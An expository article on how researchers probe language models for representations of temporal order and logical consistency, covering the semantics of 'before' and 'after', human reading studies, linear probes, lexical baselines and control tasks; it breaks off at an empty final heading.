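# How language models represent temporal order and logical consistency in sentences

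## Time in sentences and activations in models

Language models are programs that learn to predict text. A model turns each word or piece of a word in a sentence into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes its predictions from them. Researchers who study how models represent time search these activations for information about when events happen and whether the times in a sentence are consistent.

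The sentence "she ate the cake before she baked it" is grammatical and uses ordinary words, but it describes something impossible, since a cake has to be baked before anyone can eat it. A model's activations for this sentence will differ from those for "she baked the cake before she ate it" even if the model does not represent the impossibility, because the words come in a different order and people write about baking and then eating far more often than the reverse. To find out whether the model does represent it, a researcher needs to be clear about what makes a sentence about time true, how such a sentence can fail, and what exactly they are measuring inside the model.

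### Temporal markers and two kinds of order

A temporal marker is a word or form that places an event in time, such as a tense ending ("baked"), an adverb ("yesterday") or a connective ("before"). Tense and adverbs mostly locate an event relative to the moment of speaking. Connectives relate two events to each other and can do so without dating either one.

Event order is the order in which events happen, and mention order is the order in which the text names them. Readers tend to assume that the two match. On hearing "She wrote a letter and read a book", an example from Spychalska, people assume she wrote the letter first, although the events have no direct link. Linguists call this a temporal implicature, an inference about time that goes beyond the literal meaning of "and". The experiments in *When Order Matters and When It Doesn't* separate the two orders by having participants watch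 events in a game, such as two cards turning face-up one after the other, and then read a sentence that names the events in the correct or reversed order.

"Before" and "after" let a writer name events in either order without misleading anyone. Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida (2017), in *"Before" and "after"*, built an experiment on human readers from sets of four sentences like these:

| Sentence | Named first | Happened first | Same order? |
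|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scientist submitted the paper, the journal changed its policy. | submission | policy change | no |
| After the scientist submitted the paper, the journal changed its policy. | submission | submission | yes |
| The journal changed its policy before the scientist submitted the paper. | policy change | policy change | yes |
| The journal changed its policy after the scientist submitted the paper. | policy change | submission | no |

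Neither the connective nor its position settles whether the orders agree. A reader needs both.

### Four ways to fail

Sentences about time can go wrong in at least four ways, and detecting each takes different knowledge.

A tense can clash with an adverb, as in "yesterday she will leave", where "yesterday" places the departure in the past and "will" places it in the future. The clash hardly depends on the verb, and it remains if "leave" is replaced with "sing". Some linguists would call the sentence ill-formed rather than impossible, and similar sentences are acceptable in fiction ("Tomorrow was Monday"). This failure is also the easiest for a model to detect by a shortcut, because the pair "yesterday" and "will" is a lexical cue, a surface feature that predicts the label without any understanding of the sentence.

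In a contradictory order, two statements are each possible but cannot both be true, as in "Anna arrived before Ben arrived, and Ben arrived before Anna arrived." A reader can recognize the contradiction from the meaning of "before" and which name is on each side of it, without knowing anything about arrivals.

The cake sentence violates a prerequisite, because a cake must exist before someone can eat it and the sentence puts the eating before the making. *Time is of the Essence* (Hoeks, Stowe and Wunderink, 2004) uses a similar sentence, in which the police find the dead body before the murder, as an implausible filler in a reading experiment. The same structure makes sense with other events, as in "she ate the cake before she washed the plate", so the problem comes from facts about cakes and murders.

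An anachronism puts a person or thing in a period where it does not belong, as in "Julius Caesar telephoned the Senate." The tense is fine, and no adverb or connective is needed. The date of Caesar's life conflicts with the date of the telephone, but neither date appears in the sentence. We can imagine Caesar with a telephone, for example in a time-travel story, but we cannot imagine Anna and Ben each arriving first.

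A model that handles one of these might fail at another, so a result about tense clashes is weak evidence about violated prerequisites. Results on impossibilities unrelated to time, such as a man lifting a mountain, are even weaker evidence.

### What "before" and "after" require

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in "Before and After" (1964), reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, that "before" and "after" are not mirror images in the way "above" and "below" seem to be. The Parthenon was there before St Peter's was there, but it was also there after St Peter's was there, since both buildings still stand. St Peter's was also there after the Parthenon was. So "after" can hold in both directions between the same two things, while "before" cannot.

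The standard truth conditions capture the asymmetry. Write A for the set of times at which the main clause is true and B for the set of times at which the clause under the connective is true. Then:

- "A before B" holds if some time of A is earlier than every time of B: ∃t ∈ A, ∀t′ ∈ B, t < t′.
- "A after B" holds if some time of A is later than some time of B: ∃t ∈ A, ∃t′ ∈ B, t > t′.

If "A before B" is true, some time a in A is earlier than every time in B. Likewise, if "B before A" is true, some time b in B is earlier than every time in A. If both were true, then a < b because b is in B, and b < a because a is in A. This is impossible, so the two sentences contradict each other.

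The argument fails for "after". Suppose Anna was ill from Monday to Thursday and Ben from Wednesday to Friday. "Anna was ill after Ben was ill" is true because Anna was ill on Thursday and Ben was ill on Wednesday. "Ben was ill after Anna was ill" is also true because Ben was ill on Friday and Anna was ill on Monday. This sounds odd, mostly because a listener guesses that the speaker means one illness ended before the other began.

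Anyone who writes contradictory sentences for a test therefore has to choose the events carefully. "Anna arrived after Ben arrived, and Ben arrived after Anna arrived" is a contradiction only if each person arrives once and an arrival takes a single moment. Both halves of such a pair can be true if an event repeats. Anscombe notes that people can fight after it rains and it can rain after they fight, if it rains twice. Repetition also affects "before". In ordinary narrative, "I was in Greece before you were in Italy" can be true of two particular visits even if you had been to Italy years earlier. The condition above would make that sentence false, because it applies to "every time of B". Nouns are safer than clauses, because speakers take "the battle took place after the rain" to mean that the rain was over when the battle started.

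The word "every" also allows a "before" sentence to be true when B never happens. In "he died before he finished the novel", said of a writer who never finished it, B is empty. Any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so the condition for "before" requires only that he died, and the sentence is consistent. In contrast, "he finished the novel after he died" requires an actual time of finishing, later than a time of dying, and so describes a violated prerequisite. Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Limitations of a modal analysis of before and after*, show the same contrast with a man who died before he saw his grandchildren. A program that generates test items by rewriting "A before B" as "B after A" will therefore sometimes turn a possible sentence into an impossible one.

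For the cake sentence, "before" requires a time of eating earlier than every time of baking, which is logically possible. If she ate the raw batter and never baked anything, the sentence has the same form as the one about the novelist, and it is true for anyone willing to call batter a cake. It is impossible only on the ordinary reading, in which she ate a baked cake.

Linguists often credit these truth conditions to Anscombe. She states both and grants that they are often useful, but calls it absurd to treat them as a fundamental explanation. She argues that people without clocks or calendars could use "before" and "after" perfectly well, whereas talk of "every time at which" presupposes a shared way of telling the time. She builds her own account on a connective meaning roughly "and then". She also sets aside cases where the "before" clause may describe something that never happened, such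 as catching a vase before it fell, so she does not address the unfinished novel. Condoravdi (2010), in *NPI licensing in temporal clauses*, accordingly describes the formulas as a reconstruction.

They also make too many sentences true, because an empty B makes "A before B" true whenever A is true. Rett, in *Eliminating EARLIEST* (2020), attributes this objection to David Beaver and Cleo Condoravdi, who proposed a replacement in 2003. Panzeri gives an example in *Forking Paths and Polarity Items Licensing*: "The 7 years-old girl died before she saw her grandchildren." The standard condition makes this sentence true of any girl who dies at seven, but it sounds odd because nobody expected grandchildren.

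Beaver and Condoravdi define "before" and "after" in parallel. "A before B" holds if some time of A is earlier than the earliest time of B, and "A after B" holds if some time of A is later than the earliest time of B. As Condoravdi points out, these conditions agree exactly with the standard ones when B happens and has a first moment, so the results about contradiction and overlap still hold. If B never happens, Beaver and Condoravdi look for the earliest B in alternative courses of events that match the real one up to about the time of A and continue in a reasonably probable way. On this view, "Mozart died before he finished the Requiem" is true because in some likely continuation he would have finished it, later than he actually died. The sentence about the seven-year-old has no truth value because no likely continuation contains grandchildren in the relevant sense. "After" doesn't require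 alternative courses of events, since events before the time of A are already fixed.

Ogihara and Steinert-Threlkeld object that no rule fixes how long the alternative worlds must match the real one. If they match it until an instant before Mozart's death, he is dying in all of them and does not finish the Requiem. For him to live, they must diverge earlier, perhaps six months earlier. But if they diverge early enough, he might finish the Requiem before the date on which he really died, which gives the wrong answer. Krifka, in *Before and After without Coercion*, does not use alternative worlds. For Krifka, "A before B" means that A is the case when B has not yet been the case, which is equivalent to the standard condition, and listeners infer that B was expected because the sentence would otherwise be pointless. Krifka accepts that "Mozart died before he finished his requiem for jazz combo"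 is then also true.

The dispute matters for work on language models only in edge cases. All sides count "he died before he finished the novel" as consistent, so a dataset that labels it impossible is mistaken. A sentence about a child and her grandchildren is true on one theory and neither true nor false on another, so it makes a poor test item.

### What human readers do with "before" and "after"

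Psychologists developed materials of this kind long before anyone tested language models on them. Münte, Schiltz and Kutas (1998), in *When temporal terms belie conceptual order*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people read sentences that differed only in their first word, "before" or "after". The two responses diverged within 300 milliseconds over the left front of the head. The gap grew as the sentence went on, and its size correlated with the reader's working-memory span. Münte and colleagues concluded that sentences that present events out of chronological order require extra computation.

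Another explanation follows from the semantics above. "After the scientist submitted the paper" implies that the paper was submitted. "Before the scientist submitted the paper" does not, because the next words might be "she ripped it up". Readers may therefore be keeping in mind both the possibility that the event happens and the possibility that it does not. Under both explanations, "before" is harder than "after" at the start of a sentence, so Münte's sentences could not distinguish between them. An earlier study had found that the effect vanished when readers knew from general knowledge that the event had happened, as in "Before the Second World War broke out", which supports the uncertainty explanation. But Politzer-Ahles and colleagues observe that the effect was missing from the start of those sentences, before readers could have known how the clause would end.

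In their own experiment, they moved the clause to the end of the sentence. In "the journal changed its policy after the scientist submitted the paper", "after" reverses the chronology. If the extra effort comes from mentioning events out of order, the brain response should be more negative for "after" than for "before" in this position. Uncertainty about the event gives no reason to expect that reversal. Twenty native English speakers read 154 items one word at a time, with each item in one of the four forms in the table. The response was more negative for "before" at the start of a sentence (p = .039) and for "after" at the end (p = .065).

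The crucial statistic is the interaction, which tests whether the effect of the connective depends on its position. It fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = .084). Politzer-Ahles and colleagues argue that an effect predicted in advance deserves more trust than its p-value alone would justify. That is fair up to a point, but they tested only twenty readers. The correlation with working memory did not reappear. They also had raters judge how likely the "before" event in each item was to have happened, and found no sign that the more uncertain items produced a larger effect, though they do not rule out a role for uncertainty.

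Reading times collected by Hoeks and colleagues run against the mention-order explanation. Forty Dutch speakers read similar sentences clause by clause and judged whether each was plausible. If reversing chronological order makes a sentence harder to read, sentences that open with "before" should be slow. Their second clauses were read faster than those of "after" sentences, by 97 milliseconds on average. When the connective was in the second clause, "before" was slower than "after" by 110 milliseconds, though that difference was only marginally significant (p = .09). Hoeks and colleagues add that a negative shift in a brain recording need not mean difficulty, and that Münte's data might show a positive shift for a harder "after". Other behavioural studies that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues review mostly favour mention order, so the human evidence leans that way but does not settle the question.

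Researchers studying language models face almost the same problem as these experimenters. A response that differs between "before" and "after" sentences may reflect the order of events, uncertainty about whether one of them happened, or simply the different word. Varying the connective and its position independently distinguishes some of these possibilities, both in brain recordings and in a model's activations.

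### From a sentence to an activation

A language model first splits text into tokens. A common word such as "before" is usually one token, but a rare word may take several. The model gives each token a starting vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward component transforms each token's vector separately.

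A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It adds to it. If hₗ is the vector for one token when it reaches layer l, and uₗ is what that layer computes, then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information from an early layer can stay available to later ones. In most of the studies that follow, an activation is the residual stream of one token at one layer. To report "the activation for a sentence", a researcher therefore has to choose a token and a layer, or average over several.

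The choice of token is important when comparing activations for sentences about time, because most current models process text from left to right, and a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In "she ate the cake before she baked it", the activation at "before" cannot reflect the impossibility, because the model has not yet reached "baked". In "before she baked the cake, she ate it", the conflict can be detected only near the end, at "ate" or "it". Comparing activations at "before" would therefore miss the conflict in both sentences, though it would capture the connective.

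To find out whether activations carry some property, researchers commonly train a linear probe. They collect activations h from many sentences, label each sentence (1 for impossible, 0 for possible, say), and fit a classifier of the form

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w · h is the weighted sum of those numbers. The number b shifts the threshold, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used in training. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each sentence lies.

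A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so if it succeeds, the activations must represent the property in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Suppose, for the four sentences in the table, that the label is whether mention order matches event order, and that the activations contain only which connective the sentence has and whether the connective comes first. No weighted sum of those two facts classifies more than three of the four sentence types correctly, which is 75 percent if the types are equally common. A higher score would require something in the activations that combines the two facts.

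A probe can succeed without detecting an understanding of time. Many models use different tokens for the capitalized "Before" and the mid-sentence "before", and each of the four sentence types in the table has its own token: "Before", "After", "before" or "after". A probe could reach 100 percent accuracy by learning which token goes with which label, so researchers compare probes with classifiers that see only the words.

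## Building the test sentences and the controls

To test whether activations reflect the order of events, a researcher needs sentences in which the order changes but the wording doesn't reveal it. Four short sentences about eating and phoning nearly meet this requirement, but they also show how easily the wording can still reveal the order.

### One example in full

| Sentence | Connective | Where it stands | Happened first | Do the orders match? |
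|---|---|---|---|---|
| After she ate, she called. | after | front | eating | yes |
| She ate before she called. | before | middle | eating | yes |
| Before she ate, she called. | before | front | calling | no |
| She ate after she called. | after | middle | calling | no |

All four sentences mention the eating first, so the order of mention matches the order of events when the eating happened first. As with the sentences about the scientist, neither the connective nor its position is enough on its own to determine the answer.

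A little algebra shows why a weighted sum of the two gets at most three of the four right. Let c be 1 for "before" and 0 for "after", let p be 1 if the connective opens the sentence and 0 if it does not, and let the classifier answer "match" whenever the score

s = αc + βp + γ

is positive. To get all four right it needs:

- β + γ > 0 for "After she ate, she called"
- α + γ > 0 for "She ate before she called"
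- α + β + γ < 0 for "Before she ate, she called"
- γ < 0 for "She ate after she called"

Adding the first two inequalities gives α + β + 2γ > 0, and adding the last two gives α + β + 2γ < 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights gets all four sentences right. Setting α = β = 1 and γ = −½ gets three right and fails only on "Before she ate, she called". Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR) because the answer is yes when exactly one of two things holds.

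Three out of four can look like a good score, which is a reason to count complete sets as well as single sentences. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) did this in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* for a contrast unrelated to time, between contexts that call for "therefore" and contexts that call for "however". A pair counted only if the model got both members right, which guessing achieves about 25 percent of the time. The smaller version of BERT, an early model that fills in blanked-out words, was right on 73 percent of the "however" contexts and 27 percent of the "therefore" contexts, but on none of the pairs, because it preferred the same kind of word in both contexts. The additive score above would likewise complete no set of four, whereas guessing completes one in sixteen.

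Every sentence in the table names the eating first, so the label "the orders match" is identical to "the eating happened first". Adding four sentences with the verbs exchanged ("After she called, she ate" and so on) separates the two labels. The events should also have no usual order, or a model could guess the order from the verbs alone. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues wrote pairs of clauses with no causal link for this design, and dropped six of their 160 items after noticing that one clause depended on the other. *Temporarily Out of Order* uses the same four conditions with Dutch children, who hear sentences such as "Before he read the book, he climbed the tree" and pick the picture of what happened first. In any version of the design, whether the event in the connective's own clause came first is a useless label, because the connective alone determines it.

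Models keep track of the order in which a text mentions things, so a researcher who does not vary mention order and event order independently can easily mistake one for the other. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes contexts that state facts about four people, rotated so that each person appears in each position. Templates built from the order of mention predicted the model's internal states for new questions, while templates built from the person's identity predicted nothing. A probe could therefore seem to find event order in activations that encode only mention order.

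*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar confound in its test of models' answers. Its event pairs came from a fixed list, so "after" was the correct relation exactly when the list put the later event first. A regression that adjusted for the correct relation therefore also removed the effect of list order, and it found no significant effect of telling a story out of order. When the analysis crossed list order with narration order, Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the list contradicted chronology (to 0.375 and 0.232), regardless of narration order.

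### How the label leaks

The sentences in the table have the same flaw as those about the scientist. In many models, the capitalized and lower-case connectives are four different tokens, one for each row, so a classifier can label every sentence correctly by counting tokens.

A word-count baseline can hide the fact that capitalization may reveal the label. Many standard word counters convert text to lower case first, so "After she ate, she called" and "She ate after she called" contain exactly the same words but have opposite labels. The baseline then scores 50 percent, and a probe that scores 100 percent looks impressive beside it, although the capital letter could explain the whole difference.

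A constant opening phrase puts every connective in lower case: "That day, before she ate, she called" and "That day, she ate before she called". Single words now identify the connective, and an extra comma identifies its position, but a classifier that can only add these two cues gets at most three of the four sentence types right. A classifier that also uses pairs of neighboring words can get all four right, because "day before" occurs only when the connective's clause comes first. If "before" has weight +1, "after" −1, "day before" −2 and "day after" +2, the reversed sentences score −1 and the matching ones +1. This rule involves no verb, so it works equally well on events that were not in the training data.

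One remedy is to put the same phrase directly in front of the connective in both positions: "As usual, before she ate, she called" and "She ate, as usual, before she called". Both sentences have two commas, and both contain "usual, before". Some word pairs still show which connective is used and others show its position, but none shows both, so a word-pair classifier again gets three out of four right. A classifier that uses longer stretches of text can still tell the sentences apart. No design avoids this, since the sentences have to differ somewhere, so a researcher can only make the shortcut longer than the ones the baselines test for.

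### Prerequisites and held-out events

Sentences that violate a prerequisite are useful for testing because they can use the same words as possible sentences. "She baked the cake before she ate it" is possible and "she ate the cake before she baked it" is not, but a classifier cannot tell them apart by counting single words. It can still use word pairs. If the training data include the same two sentences about bread, the classifier can learn that "baked the" goes with possible sentences and "baked it" with impossible ones, and apply this to the cake.

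Using both "before" and "after" weakens that cue. "She ate the cake after she baked it" is possible and "she baked the cake after she ate it" is not, so each verb now comes first in one possible and one impossible sentence. But "before she ate" and "after she baked" still occur only in possible sentences, and "before she baked" and "after she ate" only in impossible ones. Rewording can't remove these phrases, because they express the fact that makes the sentence possible or impossible. Instead, the researcher has to keep all the sentences about baking and eating together, in either the training data or the test data, whether the food is a cake, a loaf or a pie.

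Even then, verbs of making (bake, build, write) tend to describe the earlier event in a possible sentence, so a probe could learn a rule about kinds of verbs. Chains of events help because they can put the making later, as in "she mixed the batter before she baked it", so the verb alone no longer predicts the label.

All versions of one item form a family, and keeping each family on one side of the train/test split also stops a probe from matching a test verb to its twin in the training data. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, kept pairs together for this reason. They trained probes on pairs with reversed roles, such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served", and read the activation at "served", the same verb in both. Probes on the smallest GPT-2 model stayed near chance,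 while those on RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, reached 80 to 90 percent. In another condition the verb form differed ("the meal was devoured" against "the meal was devouring"), and every probe performed at ceiling because the endings "-ed" and "-ing" were enough to distinguish the sentences.

Splitting a family of related sentences between the training and test data can distort accuracy in either direction. If two paraphrases with the same label land on opposite sides of the split, the classifier has already seen a close match to the test item, and accuracy rises. If a possible sentence is in the training data and its reversal is in the test data, a classifier that counts words will label the reversal possible too, and accuracy can fall below 50 percent. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a 2024 post by Marks on true and false statements about cities, shows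 a milder version of this effect. Some probes on a scrambled network scored below chance, which puzzled readers, and Marks gave the likely reason in the discussion. If statements about India happen to be true more often than not in the training part of a small balanced dataset, they must be false more often than not in the rest. A lexical baseline can fall below chance in the same way, which makes the real probe look better than it is.

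How much to hold out from training depends on the claim. To support a claim about impossibility in general, the researcher would hold out a whole kind of failure, for instance by training on tense clashes and testing on violated prerequisites. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports such a comparison for grammatical errors. Probes still worked on error types absent from their training data, but accuracy was higher when the training and test types matched, by 14.0 percent on average at the critical word and 6.6 percent at the end of the sentence.

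### What the words alone can do

The lexical baseline is a classifier given only the text. Researchers usually feed it TF-IDF features, which count words or word pairs and give more weight to those that few sentences share. Single words test for differences in vocabulary, word pairs for differences in local phrasing, and token counts for differences in length. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a study of Gemma 3, used all of these plus short character strings.

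These baselines can change what a result means. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. But a classifier using TF-IDF features reached 73 percent, so the words of the question account for most of the probes' gain over chance. For one Gemma model in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier came even closer, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUC. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

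Length and format can matter more than vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed a model to see whether it was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively, using one benchmark for each type. The probes reached 100 percent accuracy, but this fell to chance once the researchers subtracted what could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Sentences about time can have similar confounds. A fronted clause usually brings a comma, "prior to" is longer than "before", and adding "yesterday" only to the inconsistent sentences makes them longer.

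A stricter test uses sentences whose surface cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests whether activations show what capability a request calls for, and includes 220 misleading requests. On the capability each request was built to disguise, the probes were right 79 percent of the time and the text baselines about 62 percent. An equivalent for temporal order would be an impossible sentence with "first" and "then" in the usual places, such as "first she ate the cake, then she baked it".

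A probe can also outperform TF-IDF by using only information about individual words. If "brewed" never occurs in the training data, TF-IDF cannot learn anything about it, but a probe can use the model's vector for "brewed", which resembles those for "baked" and "cooked". *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) measured how much such vectors contribute to probes for tense, after splitting the data so that the words that reveal tense in the test set did not occur in training. A sentence representation made by adding up word vectors scored 83.7 percent when the vectors were pretrained on large amounts of text, and 60.1 percent when they were randomly initialized. Holding out words did not remove the lexical information, because the pretrained vectors of the new words carried it.

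### The embedding layer and the untrained model

A fairer lexical baseline therefore takes its features from the model's own embedding layer, which holds the token vectors before any layer has mixed them. What the comparison shows depends on which tokens the probe reads. If every sentence ends in a full stop and the probe reads only the last token, its input is identical for all sentences, so it must score at chance even if the other words predict the label.

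Averaging the embeddings of all tokens gives a meaningful baseline, a bag of words in which similar words have similar vectors. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that this average was enough to detect concepts such as ambition in Llama 3 8B. A probe for temporal order or impossibility should beat it on held-out events. Word identity also persists above the embedding layer. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear classifiers recovered the input token very well in the earliest layers, and the token still had an influence in later layers, even where it was harder to recover. A good score in layer 3 may therefore still reflect neighboring words more than meaning.

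An untrained model covers that case. It has the same architecture with random weights, so it still mixes information from different tokens but has learned nothing about language. Anything a probe extracts from it comes from the words and how the network combines them. Probes on an untrained model can be almost as accurate as probes on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes to label each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 model with two layers that take context into account. Linear probes were 97.2 percent accurate on the first layer and 96.6 percent on the second, while a probe on an untrained network placed over ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3 percent.

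### Shuffled labels

If each activation has d numbers, a linear probe can fit any labeling of d + 1 points in general position. Activations in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 numbers, so a probe can reach 100 percent accuracy on a few hundred training sentences even if their labels are random. Only accuracy on held-out sentences is evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and even that can be high by luck when there are few held-out sentences.

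A permutation test estimates how often a probe would do this well by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and records its held-out accuracy, and does this N times. If k of the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). The researcher should shuffle labels only within each family of sentences about the same event, so that every event keeps its original number of "possible" and "impossible" labels.

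With few pairs, this test cannot produce a very small p-value. Ten pairs, for example, can be labeled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Swapping every label only reverses the probe's weights, so the true labeling always ties with its opposite, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Multiplying by 35 to correct for testing 35 layers raises that minimum to about 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

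Shuffling the labels does not reveal whether a probe relies on lexical cues. It breaks the labels' link to both wording and meaning, so a probe that relies entirely on the capital letter of "Before" passes this control easily. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses shuffled labels only to check that accuracy depends on the real pairing of labels and activations. It adds a text-only classifier and held-out scenario types to check for shortcuts.

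### Sentence probability

People seldom write that someone ate a cake before baking it, so a model will usually give that sentence a low probability. Because the model computes this probability from its activations, a probe trained on them to separate possible from impossible sentences may detect how surprising a sentence is rather than whether it is possible.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers add the logarithms instead, because the product becomes tiny:

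log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

The simplest control is a classifier given only each sentence's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the sentence is under the language model. If this classifier does as well as the probe, surprisal is enough to explain the probe's accuracy. A more informative control adds sentences that are possible but strange, such as "she baked the cake before she buried it". If the probe classifies these as impossible, it is measuring surprisal rather than impossibility.

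Raw probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to consistency, so comparisons work best within a minimal pair. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) scored sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 1987" and the same sentence with "is", for every year from 1900 to 2250. The probabilities of both versions rose toward the end of the model's training data and then dropped sharply, so a cutoff on sentence probability would partly sort the sentences by year, whether or not the tense fits. Comparing the two versions with each other removes most of the year's effect, because they have the same number of tokens and differ only in the verb. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) instead trains a second probe to predict the model's token probabilities from its activations. A researcher can then check whether the two probes rely on the same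 direction.

### Markers the probe has never met

If a probe trained on "before" and "after" has found a representation of event order, it should also work on "prior to" and "following". "She ate prior to the call" mentions the events in the order they happened, and "Prior to the meal, she called" mentions them in reverse. Success on such sentences rules out the possibility that the probe relies on a rule specific to the words "before" and "after".

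*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) lists 24 temporal connectives, 12 for each direction, and uses invented events such as Wugfest and Daxday so that prior knowledge of them cannot help a model answer. It also puts some connectives at the start of the sentence ("Once Wugfest took place, Daxday happened"), which changes the order in which the events are mentioned but not the order in which they happen. It tests models' answers, but a researcher could use the same sentences for probes. The event-labeling guidelines in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) add the verbs "preceded" and "followed", as well as order that follows from logic alone, such as a question coming before its answer.

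Each new marker needs its own crossed design. In active sentences, the verb alone predicts whether the order of mention matches the order of events, because "the call preceded the meal" mentions the events in the order they happened and "the meal followed the call" reverses them. Adding passive versions fixes this, since "the meal was preceded by the call" reverses the order and "the call was followed by the meal" keeps it.

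Transfer to a new connective is also easier than it looks. The vector for "prior" probably resembles the one for "before", so a probe that has learned only a cue based on "before" may apply it to "prior to" as well. A baseline using averaged embeddings should therefore be given the same transfer test. Sentences without a connective, such as "when she ate, she had already called", are harder because only the verb forms give the order. Corpora that contrast explicit time expressions with sentences that only imply a time horizon follow the same logic.

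### Control tasks and selectivity

Most of these controls test what information is in the text, but Hewitt and Liang were worried about the probe. A powerful enough classifier can learn a task by itself from any vectors that identify the words, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about how the model organizes language.

They proposed a control task that only memorization can solve. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For parts of speech, "dog" might become a preposition and "ran" an adjective, everywhere. They then computed

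selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have memorized nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first but more selective (31.4), perhaps because probes on the first layer relied more on the identity of each word.

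Critics soon attacked the premise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation containing it. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

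Here H measures uncertainty in bits. Any probe's estimate of I(T; R) is too low on average, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. Instead of using random labels as a control, they compare the activation R with a reduced version c(R) that keeps, for example, only the word's identity, and report the gain I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). For parts of speech, BERT showed a gain over word identity in only five of eleven languages.

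Their argument implies that a good enough classifier working from plain text could match any probe, because a model computes its activations from the sentence and they cannot contain more information about its meaning than the sentence does. When a probe beats a word-pair baseline, this shows that the model has made the property easier to read out, not that it has added knowledge. Selectivity is one attempt to measure that ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure penalizes both errors and complicated probes, and Voita and Titov found that it doesn't need the kind of tuning Hewitt and Liang recommended.

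The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), showed that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent controls. Selectivity can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts labels by prompting the model scored 74.5 percent on random word labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels.

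Researchers still use control tasks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigns random tags to words as Hewitt and Liang did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the same formula but describes the control as random labels for inputs, which omits an important detail. If every sentence gets its own random label, nothing learned in training can help on new sentences, and control accuracy stays at chance. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus 50 points and adds no information beyond accuracy. The same happens if researchers give each family a random label and hold out whole families.

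A control task for sentences therefore has to attach random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) attaches them to position. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often with earlier activations. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had detected more than position.

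A good control for the before/after design is a second XOR that has no meaning. In the post on XORs, Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and trained a probe to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The probe was nearly perfect on Llama 2 13B, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this. When Marks scrambled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat the 75 percent accuracy possible from simply adding the two features, so training contributed to the original result.

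"The orders match" is also an XOR, of connective and position. A probe that exceeds 75 percent accuracy shows that the activations combine the two, but a model might combine them for the same unknown reason that it combines "Alice" with "not". A researcher should therefore add an arbitrary name to the before/after sentences and also probe for the XOR of name and connective. Only the margin over that result is evidence that the model represents event order. The margin may be large, since models may not always combine unrelated features. One reader of the post, using product reviews and a different model, found that accuracy did not exceed 75 percent. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that reading out an XOR in a toy network required much larger weights than reading out a simple feature, so probes with a penalty on large weights would tend to miss the XOR.

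### After every control

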